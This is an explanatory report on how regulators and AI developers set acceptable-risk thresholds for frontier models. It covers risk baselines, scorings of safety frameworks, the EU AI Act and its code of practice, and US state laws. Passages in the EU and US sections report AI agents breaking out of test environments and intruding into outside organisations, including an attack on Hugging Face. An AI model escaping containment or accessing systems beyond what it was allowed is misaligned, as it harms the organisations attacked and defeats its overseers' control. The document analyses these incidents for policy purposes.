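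Choosing a baseline for comparison is difficult. Koessler and colleagues list several possible baselines for AI, including a world without current AI systems, a world with only competitors' systems, and a world that also contains the company's own earlier models. The choice can determine whether a model meets the threshold. In the previous section's example, amateurs succeeded in making a biological weapon 0.05 times a year without AI, and a regulator allowed a model to add up to 0.03. If companies release ten models in a row and each adds 0.01 to what the earlier ones made possible, every model stays within the limit when the baseline includes its predecessors, but the fourth exceeds it when the baseline is a world without AI, because the total increase has reached 0.04.

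If the regulator compares each model with those already on sale, all ten pass easily. No company exceeds the limit, but successes rise from one every twenty years to about one every seven (0.15 a year). If the regulator instead compares each model with a world without AI, the fourth fails because the total increase has reached 0.04 a year. HSE faced the same problem when it chose a limit for each nuclear plant instead of one for all of them.

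A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it could lead a regulator to refuse the fourth model even if withholding it would prevent hardly any attacks. It is probably best to keep both figures, using the marginal risk to judge whether refusing one model would help and the total risk to judge whether the whole industry is creating too much. A single company has little reason to calculate the total and no power to limit it.

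OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Its High threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so newer chatbots don't make the threshold harder to cross. But when the company decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, its advisory group considers the risk from other developers' models. A model can therefore count as High against the 2021 baseline and still get weaker safeguards because of models that rivals released recently.

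### Scoring the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria and gave a reason and supporting quotations for each score, so a company that disagreed could see why it had lost marks.

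Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
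| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance quickly, because most of the practices are already in use somewhere in the industry. Analysis and evaluation is harder to improve, since even combining the industry's best practices would score only 39 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on one part of it, stating a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk the company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

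The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Where a company doesn't publish a list of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. OpenAI published one in 2025 and explained, for example, that it had moved political persuasion out of the framework because persuasion needed other remedies. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the industry, still called the new version of the framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It complained, among other things, that OpenAI says little about how sure it has to be that the safeguards work.

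Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scores also depend on judgement. The researchers took their criteria from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also one of the scorers, and another group might have weighted them differently. Some of the results are now out of date, including Anthropic's top score, which is for a policy it replaced two months later.

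The finding on risk tolerance is more robust than the totals because it doesn't depend on the weights, and anyone can check it by looking for a probability in the frameworks. The companies' best defence is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well enough to compare them with a limit, which is also why Koessler and colleagues didn't want such limits to decide anything by themselves. But a company can state a tolerance without an accurate estimate, as HSE did when it published its limits for nuclear risk despite similar doubts about the calculations.

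Vague promises matter more now that governments have begun to base legal requirements on them. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to give regulators a framework of this kind, and a Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. It is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to do what is "appropriate", so such a law gives developers a reason to keep their promises general. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit the legal requirements, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

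### A proposal for shared limits

InfoCom reports that by December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared safety standards that would limit how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The standards would set common thresholds, and a developer whose model was about to cross one would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI has found this monitoring harder as models improve.

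Shared standards would address the complaint about rivals, because a company would no longer fall behind for being careful. Altman and Brockman also accepted the legitimacy argument, at least in principle, writing that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. But they left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The voluntary White House accord that several AI companies had signed in September also left enforcement to the companies.

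OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate but, like the amount of computation used in training, it is only distantly related to any particular harm. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own models' scores to encourage a common standard, but it calculated them with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

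## European AI law and the developer's own acceptance criteria

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding rules for many kinds of AI. For two kinds, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models with systemic risk, it largely leaves developers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. General-purpose models with systemic risk are the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole European market. For high-risk systems, the Act itself requires developers to reduce risk to an acceptable level, though this duty won't apply before December 2027. For the general-purpose models, the Act requires developers only to assess and mitigate the risks, and a 2025 code of practice adds the test of whether those risks are acceptable.

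### As far as possible or as far as reasonable

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and test the result. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't say who judges. In practice this will usually be the developer, because self-certification is the default for these systems.

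Lawmakers disagreed about how far a developer must reduce a risk before accepting what remains. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called that unworkable and traced the phrase to EU law on medical devices. That law defines it as reducing risk as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, an electric surgical tool would be safer at a power too low to work, but under this definition the manufacturer doesn't have to lower the power that far. The Commission left the definition out of its AI proposal.

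The Commission had also interpreted the phrase strictly in 2010, when it objected to a medical standard that treated "as far as possible" like Britain's ALARP. The standards body then clarified that European manufacturers could not consider cost. The organisations that certify devices reported that they were unsure where risk reduction should stop, and some consultants told manufacturers to put the economics in a separate document. Manufacturers now satisfy the rule largely by showing that their precautions are "state of the art", which in practice seems to mean good industry practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared that large technology companies would set the state of the art for AI precautions. They noted that Google had just announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepts to keep up with OpenAI.

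Suppose software for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects 400 of 10,000 qualified people a year. Better training data would cut that to 300 and cost €200,000 a year, or €2,000 for each wrongful rejection avoided. A custom-built model would cut it further, to 290, for another €5 million a year, or €500,000 for each. A developer who must reduce the risk as far as possible has to pay for both, while one who must do what is reasonable has to buy the better data but can almost certainly refuse the custom model.

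Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred reasonableness, the standard courts already apply in negligence cases. Courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. Under this standard, a system may remain unacceptable even after every feasible precaution if its benefits are too small. They acknowledged a strong objection. Judges find such weighing hard, and here a company with an interest in low costs would do it. In response, they proposed favouring precaution when in doubt, as ALARP does, and giving regulators and affected people a say in what counts as acceptable.

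The European Parliament's draft went some way towards this. The table compares it with the Commission's proposal and the final text.

| | Commission (2021) | Parliament (2023) | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk must be | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Developers must reduce risks | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
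| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against risk measures | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned in the article |

The final text also adopts a limit proposed by the Council, which represents national governments. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

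It is still unclear whether the developer in the example must pay for the custom model. The model is technically feasible, and the word "technically" seems to rule out even the argument that a measure is economically infeasible, which American industries could still make after the cotton dust case. But the developer could argue that it cannot "reasonably" mitigate a risk that costs €500,000 a person to remove. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that Parliament's phrase would work only alongside the other references to reasonableness in its draft, and lawmakers dropped several of those. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using ALARP to interpret the final text.

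Article 9 also requires developers to test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The hiring company might require that its software wrongly reject no more than 3 percent of qualified applicants. The threshold has to suit the system's purpose, but the Act gives no figure. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including this testing, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

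### One model's route to the market

The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Independent experts drafted the code of practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. A company may sign it or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, in which Commitment 4 covers whether that risk is acceptable. An imaginary model, here called Heron, will illustrate the steps.

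Heron's developer first writes a framework for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each danger, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one higher than the model has reached. It may add risk estimates to these definitions. It must also explain why the tiers keep the risk acceptable and forecast when it will have a model in a higher tier than any so far.

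For cyberattacks, the developer chooses a test of 40 attacks on well-defended practice networks. A model that completes fewer than 20 percent of them is in tier 1 and needs no special safeguards. A model that completes 20 to 60 percent is in tier 2 and needs filters that refuse hacking requests. A model that completes more than 60 percent is in tier 3, and the developer will offer its hacking abilities only to vetted security firms.

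Heron completes 22 of the 40 attacks, or 55 percent, which puts it in tier 2 before the developer adds a safety margin. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of its abilities and safeguards that people get around. It doesn't specify the size of the margin, so the developer chooses it. A margin of 4 percentage points keeps Heron in tier 2, but a margin of 8 moves it to tier 3. The margin matters as much here as the multiplier does in British law. If the 40 attacks are a sample of what real attackers might try, chance alone could put the score off by about 15 points in either direction.

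The developer must then estimate the probability and severity of harm. The Code accepts words as well as numbers, so the developer can rate a serious attack aided by Heron as "unlikely" and its impact as "high".

Independent evaluators also test Heron. They must not depend on the developer financially. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, which for most tests means at least 20 working days. A developer that searches and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them but must allow for the added uncertainty. Suppose the evaluators, who are better at getting results out of the model, complete 26 attacks, or 65 percent. That puts Heron in tier 3 even without a margin. The evaluators report the result but have no vote on the release.

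The developer's own criteria don't allow it to release Heron with filters alone. Signatories promise that they "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer has to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Heron's developer restricts the hacking abilities to vetted firms, checks that ordinary customers can't reach them and concludes that the risk is now acceptable. The top tier has led to stronger safeguards and a delay, much as OpenAI's Critical level did for Astra.

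The developer explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to explain why the risks are acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail and whether the evaluators influenced the decision. The report is due by the time Heron goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and receives the main reasons without delay. Heron needs no approval from the AI Office, unlike an airliner, which needs the FAA's certificate before it can carry passengers.

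Commitment 4 does not require the developer to consider whether Heron's benefits justify its risks. Elsewhere the Code encourages safeguards that preserve useful abilities, for instance in biomedical research. A developer presumably thinks about benefits when it sets its tiers, but its official justification can omit them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino similarly criticized medical manufacturers who kept their cost analysis in a separate document.

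### What the AI Office can do

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on sale when the duties began have extra time to comply, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says the AI Office can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. The office could ask Heron's developer why tier 3 starts at 60 percent, or rerun the 40 attacks. The Act also lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, inadequate safeguards can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever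 is higher. For a company with annual sales of €40 billion, the penalty could reach €1.2 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

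In the autumn the AI Office turned to the incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and intrusions by Anthropic's models into three organisations. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*.

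In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information. By then it had not fined either company or found that either had broken the Act. According to KultureGeek, the Commission also wants to know how the two companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents. That question is closer to the decision about acceptable risk, but none of the questions reported so far is about where a company draws its tiers or how large a margin it uses.

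Virkkunen seems to want a stricter rule than the Code contains. According to cash.ch, she said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Under the Code, a company may sell such a system if it judges that the safeguards make the risk acceptable.

### Refusals and calls for delay

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. At least one requirement does go beyond the Act's text. The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, but only the Code expressly requires outsiders to take part. Virkkunen nevertheless described external testing to reporters as an obligation under the Act.

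In a statement published with the safety chapter, the chairs who led its drafting said they had revised it over several rounds with comments from developers, independent experts and civil society, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Under the Code, a developer may also reach the same level of safety by other means. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still show in its own way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has warned companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information.

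Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety chapter, which could stop it from releasing a model, and rejected the parts about copyright and transparency. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and that the copyright rules overreached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Arab48.

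In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, sent the Commission a letter asking it to pause the main duties for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and complicated and would make Europe less competitive. The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, although nobody could enforce them for the first year. The Digital Omnibus later gave companies much of the delay they had requested for high-risk systems. Mistral signed both the letter and the Code, which shows that a company could want a delay without rejecting the substance of the rules.

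### The compute trigger

A model falls under the systemic-risk rules if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, unless the developer can persuade the Commission that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of text fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters and the same text would hardly be more dangerous, but it takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ calculations and exceeds the threshold.

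The trigger is useful because a developer can calculate a model's total training compute before training starts and tell the Commission early, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. But more models reach a fixed threshold each year as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, training at the threshold costs an eighth as much after six years. The trigger can also miss dangerous models, because a developer can improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers, which doesn't count as training.

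The Code's chairs shared part of this criticism. They had written the safety chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They wrote that the trigger might have been appropriate when lawmakers passed the Act, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the trigger, let developers contest it quickly and consider triggers based on capability. They also asked the Commission to say clearly that it would enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

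The number of companies affects how well the AI Office can check acceptance decisions. Signatories must generally update the report on their most capable model every six months if its abilities have changed. Fifteen companies would send about 30 updates a year, while a hundred would send 200. The chairs thought the AI Office's safety unit needed 100 people even for fifteen companies. They also urged the Commission to pay technical staff more and recruit them faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

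### Does a self-chosen limit restrain anyone?

A company that writes its criteria before it tests a model will find it harder to explain away a bad result. The Code gives some support to this practice by requiring a developer to complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. But the developer may revise the framework later, and the Code doesn't forbid doing so after the test results arrive. Heron's developer could respond to the evaluators' 65 percent by moving the start of tier 3 to 70 percent and using a margin of 4 points, which would put Heron back in tier 2.

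The developer would have to disclose this to the regulator, though. Every revision needs a written explanation, and the AI Office must receive the full framework within five working days. The report on Heron must also include the evaluators' findings, if confidentiality allows. Before the Code, Stelling and colleagues found companies weakening their commitments without giving clear reasons, and nobody could require them to give any. The public still sees much less than the regulator, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk.

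A developer could also set lenient tiers from the start. The AI Office can object that they are not "appropriate" or "state of the art", but the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice. Where nobody has derived a good threshold, the Office has little to compare the developer's tiers with.

The Code's rules for comparing models are another weak point. Signatories may skip external evaluation if a new model is no riskier than an earlier "safe reference model". A model that was on sale before the Code appeared can serve as the reference without having been assessed under the Code, provided the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The developer may also disregard small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, which leaves some room for the baseline to shift.

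Self-chosen criteria under the Code therefore probably restrain companies more than the voluntary frameworks did, mainly because a regulator can ask about changes and impose fines. How much more depends on whether the AI Office questions a company's reasons. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and it can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as one of them.

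### Models that never go on sale

Suppose Heron's successor is too dangerous to sell, but the company uses it for a year to write software and help train the next model. The Code appears to cover this, because it defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. The company has therefore promised not to use the model unless the risk is acceptable. It must also run lighter tests at points it has chosen during development and report serious incidents.

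However, the full assessment and the report to the AI Office are due before a sale. If the company never sells the successor, it may never have to send the AI Office a justification for using it. Reports on its other models would give the AI Office some warning, because they must describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ. The AI Office would still know least about a model the company considers too dangerous to release.

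The Act is less clear than the Code. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face. The Commission's view has some support in the Act's preamble, under which models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

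Under the official's reading, the regulator can act after an escape, but it is unclear whether it can check beforehand that the company had good reason to think the test environment would contain the model. Bloomberg's sources suggested more broadly that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission agrees, a company would need an adequate risk assessment for a model it is still testing, whether or not the model escapes.

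## American AI law and the dispute over who decides

The European Union lets developers choose their own limits but gives a regulator the power to question them. In the United States, Congress has passed no comparable law, so the binding rules for frontier AI have come from the states. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a bill to ban the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the other in 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban. Both states now require large developers to publish their own limits and keep to them.

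### California's ban on unreasonable risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the computation that triggers the European rules. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or other harms of similar gravity. The definition also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks, or from certain crimes by a model acting with little human supervision. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm, or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

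The bill specified how severe the harm had to be but not how probable, and it did not define "unreasonable". The Supreme Court had left "significant risk" similarly open in the benzene case. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care and listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for deciding whether they had: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

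A hypothetical example shows what a court would have had to decide. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $500 million in damage by 2 in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 million a year. A filter that halves the added risk saves $500,000 a year on average. A careful developer would install the filter if it cost $100,000 a year, but if it cost $5 million a year, a court might well excuse the developer for not installing it.

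With the filter in place, the court would still have to decide whether the remaining 1 in 1,000 risk is unreasonable. Courts in negligence cases normally consider how useful an activity is, so they might have allowed this risk for a model that speeds up medical research but not for one that writes advertisements. The release ban did not mention benefits.

The developer would have made the first judgment. It needed no permission to release a model, but within 30 days it had to send the state's attorney general a statement signed by a senior officer. From 2026, the bill also required a yearly independent audit. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the developer or award damages. If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

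### The objections and the veto

Fortune (2024) reported vocal pushback from Silicon Valley in the week of the vote on California's AI safety bill. The California Chamber of Commerce thought AI regulation was still in its infancy, and its president said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's leading position at risk (CalChamber (2024)). People also disagreed about what the bill meant. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that people called it everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and that possible misreadings influenced the final amendments.

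The industry was divided. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who believed in the technology's benefits but listed risks as severe as human extinction. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Wiener made the usual argument for prudential regulation, that governments have a history of waiting for a technology to do harm and regretting it afterwards.

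Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

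The point about smaller models was sound. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. A rule that misses some dangerous models can still restrain the ones it covers.

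Newsom's complaint about basic functions is weaker. The release ban would have applied only to models that posed a risk of critical harm, so it would not have stopped a large model that was good only for harmless tasks. Its developer would still have had to pay for a safety protocol and an audit. Europe's rules for high-risk systems depend instead on the setting in which a system is used. That works for software that ranks job applicants, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon won't be using it in a setting that the law lists.

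In his message, Newsom did not discuss how much risk California should allow, or whether "unreasonable" was the right test. He asked for rules based on evidence and science, but evidence could only improve the estimate of the risk. It could not settle how much risk to allow.

In his press release, Wiener pointed out that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also warned that the industry's voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argued that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, tell the public what it was and follow it. That describes much of the text fairly, but it understates the ban, which could have applied even to a company that followed its policy perfectly.

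### What the states enacted

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their final report in June 2025 became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Like SB 1047, the law sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for likelihood.

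The definition determines which risks a developer must address, but not which it may accept. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model crosses one. A company that accepted a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 51 people would apparently satisfy the law if it described its approach honestly and followed it. Few companies would want to publish such a figure, which gives them another reason to use words like "acceptable" instead of numbers.

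California's definition also covers much smaller harms than the one OpenAI chose for itself in its *Preparedness Framework*. A billion-dollar incident is large enough for the state's definition, but OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. This may be one reason OpenAI published a separate document to show how its practices fit the law.

SB 53 handles marginal risk better than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, harm from information didn't count if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information from any source other than a covered model, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller chatbot that gave the same dangerous instructions. SB 53 excludes harm from information only if the information is available from something other than a foundation model, and foundation models include general-purpose chatbots of any size. Developers therefore can't cite one another's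 models to excuse a harm, and the baseline for marginal risk doesn't change each time a company releases a new model.

The law also deals with part of the problem of counting computation by including later training in the total. Its threshold is again 10²⁶ calculations, so a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ in its first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in later reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and falls under the law. The extra calculations a model makes when it reasons for longer still don't count.

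Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The Office would therefore learn about a model that its developer uses internally but considers too dangerous to sell, whereas the European authorities might not receive a full report on it. But the law gives the Office no power to decide that the risk is too high.

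New York came closer to setting a limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to put safeguards in place before releasing a model. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called such duties "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

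Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on deploying models that risk a catastrophe and copied most of its framework requirements from California. It also lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50.

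Cooley also writes that the amendment dropped a yearly audit. However, the bill the legislature passed in 2025 contains no audit requirement. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the audit requirement was in the bill as first introduced. MultiState adds that California's expert group had recommended third-party audits, which SB 53 left out.

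New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million for any violation in California. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer earns more than $1 million a day, so the fines matter less than the publicity and the possibility of further rules. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law and has broad power to make such rules.

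Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimated Illinois, California and New York together account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. The yearly audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

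Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes one of model risks and mitigations. The difference matters if, for example, a company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes 60 percent of a set of practice cyberattacks. A compliance auditor can check whether the company ran the test properly, got 55 percent and recorded it. To judge whether 60 percent was a sensible threshold, an auditor would need some standard of acceptable risk to compare it with.

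| Law | Main requirement | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | No release at unreasonable risk, plus yearly audits | The developer, then a court |
| New York RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No deployment at unreasonable risk | The developer, then a court |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer |
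| New York RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Disclosure, and yearly audits from 2028 | The developer, with an auditor checking its work |

Disclosure may still be a sensible first step. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main task of AI regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. The committee that studied chemical regulation in 1983 also considered lack of data the basic problem. But a regulator can collect reports for years without having to say what would be too dangerous, so the developers' thresholds may become the accepted ones by default.

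### The White House accord

The White House wants Congress to override state laws like these. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises the administration's proposal as a national standard without new regulatory bodies. If Congress adopted this proposal, it could remove the states' power to set a limit on risk without setting one itself.

The administration has so far relied on a promise, a two-page accord that President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.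 An internal team is to check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them as well. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not specify a level of acceptable risk. The internal team and the outside auditor have to determine whether the controls are "operating as intended", which depends on what the company intended. A filter that stops 98 percent of dangerous requests fails this test if the company designed it to stop 99 percent, while another company's filter that lets through five times as many passes if it was designed to stop 90 percent and does so.

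The accord's nearest thing to a fixed standard is that companies are to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Taken literally, this allows no such incidents, but the accord has no penalty if one occurs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, three of the signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had already disclosed testing incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

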